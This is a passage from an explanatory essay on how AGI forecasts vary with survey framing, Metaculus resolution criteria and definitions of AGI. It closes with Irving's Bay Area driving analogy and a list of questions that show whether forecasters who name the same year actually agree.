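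Forecasts also depend on how a survey asks for a date. It can ask for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, or for the chance that the event will happen by a given year. Answers to the second kind of question tend to imply later dates. According to Sarma and colleagues, changing the framing can move estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

Their own report describes the 2047 forecast inconsistently. Language models drafted most of the report, and the researchers checked and revised it. In one place it says the forecast is about machines that outperform humans at every task. Elsewhere it uses the words "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which come from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. A machine could meet the second standard long before the first.

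The survey's answers date from 2023, before reasoning models, but in early 2026 it was still the most recent large expert survey of its kind. The medians in the 2022 survey had been 2060 and 2164, so they moved 13 and 48 years closer in a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is newer and published its first results in November 2025. Its median expert thought AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, which is a forecast of impact and can't be converted into a date for AGI.

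The panel also asked a much more definite question, whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave this an 81% chance and another quarter gave it only 30%. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came ten months after the panel published. Although the experts had disagreed widely, they were forecasting the same event, so they could find out who was closer.

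### Metaculus: rules that decide the answer

Forecasting websites have to define the event precisely so they can score predictions. Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts, has two long-running questions, one about "weakly general" AI and one about general AI. For each, a single system has to pass four tests.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-based Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
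| Language or knowledge | 90% on a test of what pronouns refer to | 90% on average, and at least 75% in each subject, on a broad exam called MMLU |
| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages | 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Fourth test | Explore 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions |
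| Median forecast, February 2026 | About 2027 | About 2031 |

The medians come from the newsletter *AGI Timelines* (2026), which also reports that a quarter of the forecasts for general AI were for 2027 or earlier. Sarma and colleagues put the median for general AI at about 2033 in early 2026, down from about 2070 in 2020. Both sets of figures predate Astra and METR's report, and users have had plenty of reason to revise their forecasts since.

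Because a system must pass all four tests, the date for general AI depends on the hardest one, which is probably the model car test. A system that did all the world's office work but could not control a robot hand would fail, although it might well meet the definition in OpenAI's charter. A robot could also pass all four tests and still be unable to run a project for a month or remember what it learned last week. Sarma and colleagues consider the Metaculus standard lower than many common definitions. They argue that sites like Metaculus are likely to produce earlier dates than surveys because a question with checkable rules has to be narrower than the idea behind it.

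A system could meet the criteria for general AI before anyone had shown that it was weakly general. The weaker question limits the system to 100 hours of play on a video game from 1984, which is a crude test of learning efficiency, and the stronger question has no similar test. Metaculus may also settle a question some time after a system could first have passed, because someone has to run the tests on one system and publish the results, and AI companies have no particular interest in the game.

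### The drive to the Bay Area

These differences may matter less while AGI is still far off. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares the situation to driving across the country to the San Francisco Bay Area. The driver doesn't need to know exactly where the Bay Area begins until they are nearly there. Toner makes much the same argument with her image of a fuzzy cloud.

It is a good argument about the past. San Francisco and San Jose are about 50 miles apart, so for a driver leaving New York, some 2,900 miles away, choosing one over the other changes the length of the trip by less than 2%. Similarly, an AI researcher in 2005 could work toward AGI without settling whether it meant matching the median adult or the best expert, because the next few years of work would have been the same.

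The comparison also explains why definitions seem unimportant when progress is fast. A driver going 100 miles an hour reaches San Jose half an hour after San Francisco, and few people would argue over that difference. If AI is improving as fast as METR thinks, a regulator who spends a year choosing between two definitions may find that AI systems already meet both.

But this view assumes that the same line of research leads to every kind of AGI. Current research may not produce AI with the brain's full range of abilities, including an athlete's control of the body, without the breakthroughs that Hassabis says are missing. Definitions based on learning efficiency may also require different research from those based on jobs. If so, the choice of definition matters well before anyone builds AGI, because it determines which research to fund and which warning signs to watch for.

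Irving's comparison to drivers approaching the Bay Area implies that definitions of AGI start to matter when AGI is close. By late 2026 it is close enough, and some of Agüera y Arcas's colleagues would say it has existed since 2023. The comparison therefore supports taking the definitions more seriously now than people needed to ten years ago.

### Questions that expose a hidden disagreement

Other terms used in forecasts cause the same problem as AGI. After METR's report, Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might no longer be in control of its future within three to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi lists half a dozen events that a "timeline" might refer to, from the development of a particular capability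 to the death of everyone on Earth.

When two people name the same year, a few questions usually show whether they agree:

- What would an outsider be able to observe on the day it happens?
- Does the system only have to exist in a laboratory, or do people have to be using it at work?
- Is the date the earliest plausible one, the median, or one the forecaster is nearly sure of?
- Does the forecast assume that no government or company deliberately slows things down?
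- Which result in the next year would move the date back?
- If the other person's event happened tomorrow, how far would this person's own date move?

The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is explicitly conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, while Mint reported no condition on Hassabis's forecast of two to three years. If governments agreed on a pause next spring, the event the project predicted could happen years after 2027 without the forecast having been wrong.

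The last question is the most useful because its answer is a conditional probability, which two matching dates don't provide. Suppose Anthropic announced next month that it would rather keep the AIs that do its research than its human researchers. Kokotajlo would expect AI that beats top experts at everything to follow soon. Hassabis might also move his date forward if he thought such a system could find the missing breakthroughs. Marcus could accept the announcement and still expect no AGI this decade, reasoning that a system can be excellent at improving language models but unable to produce a new theory of physics or a new kind of painting.
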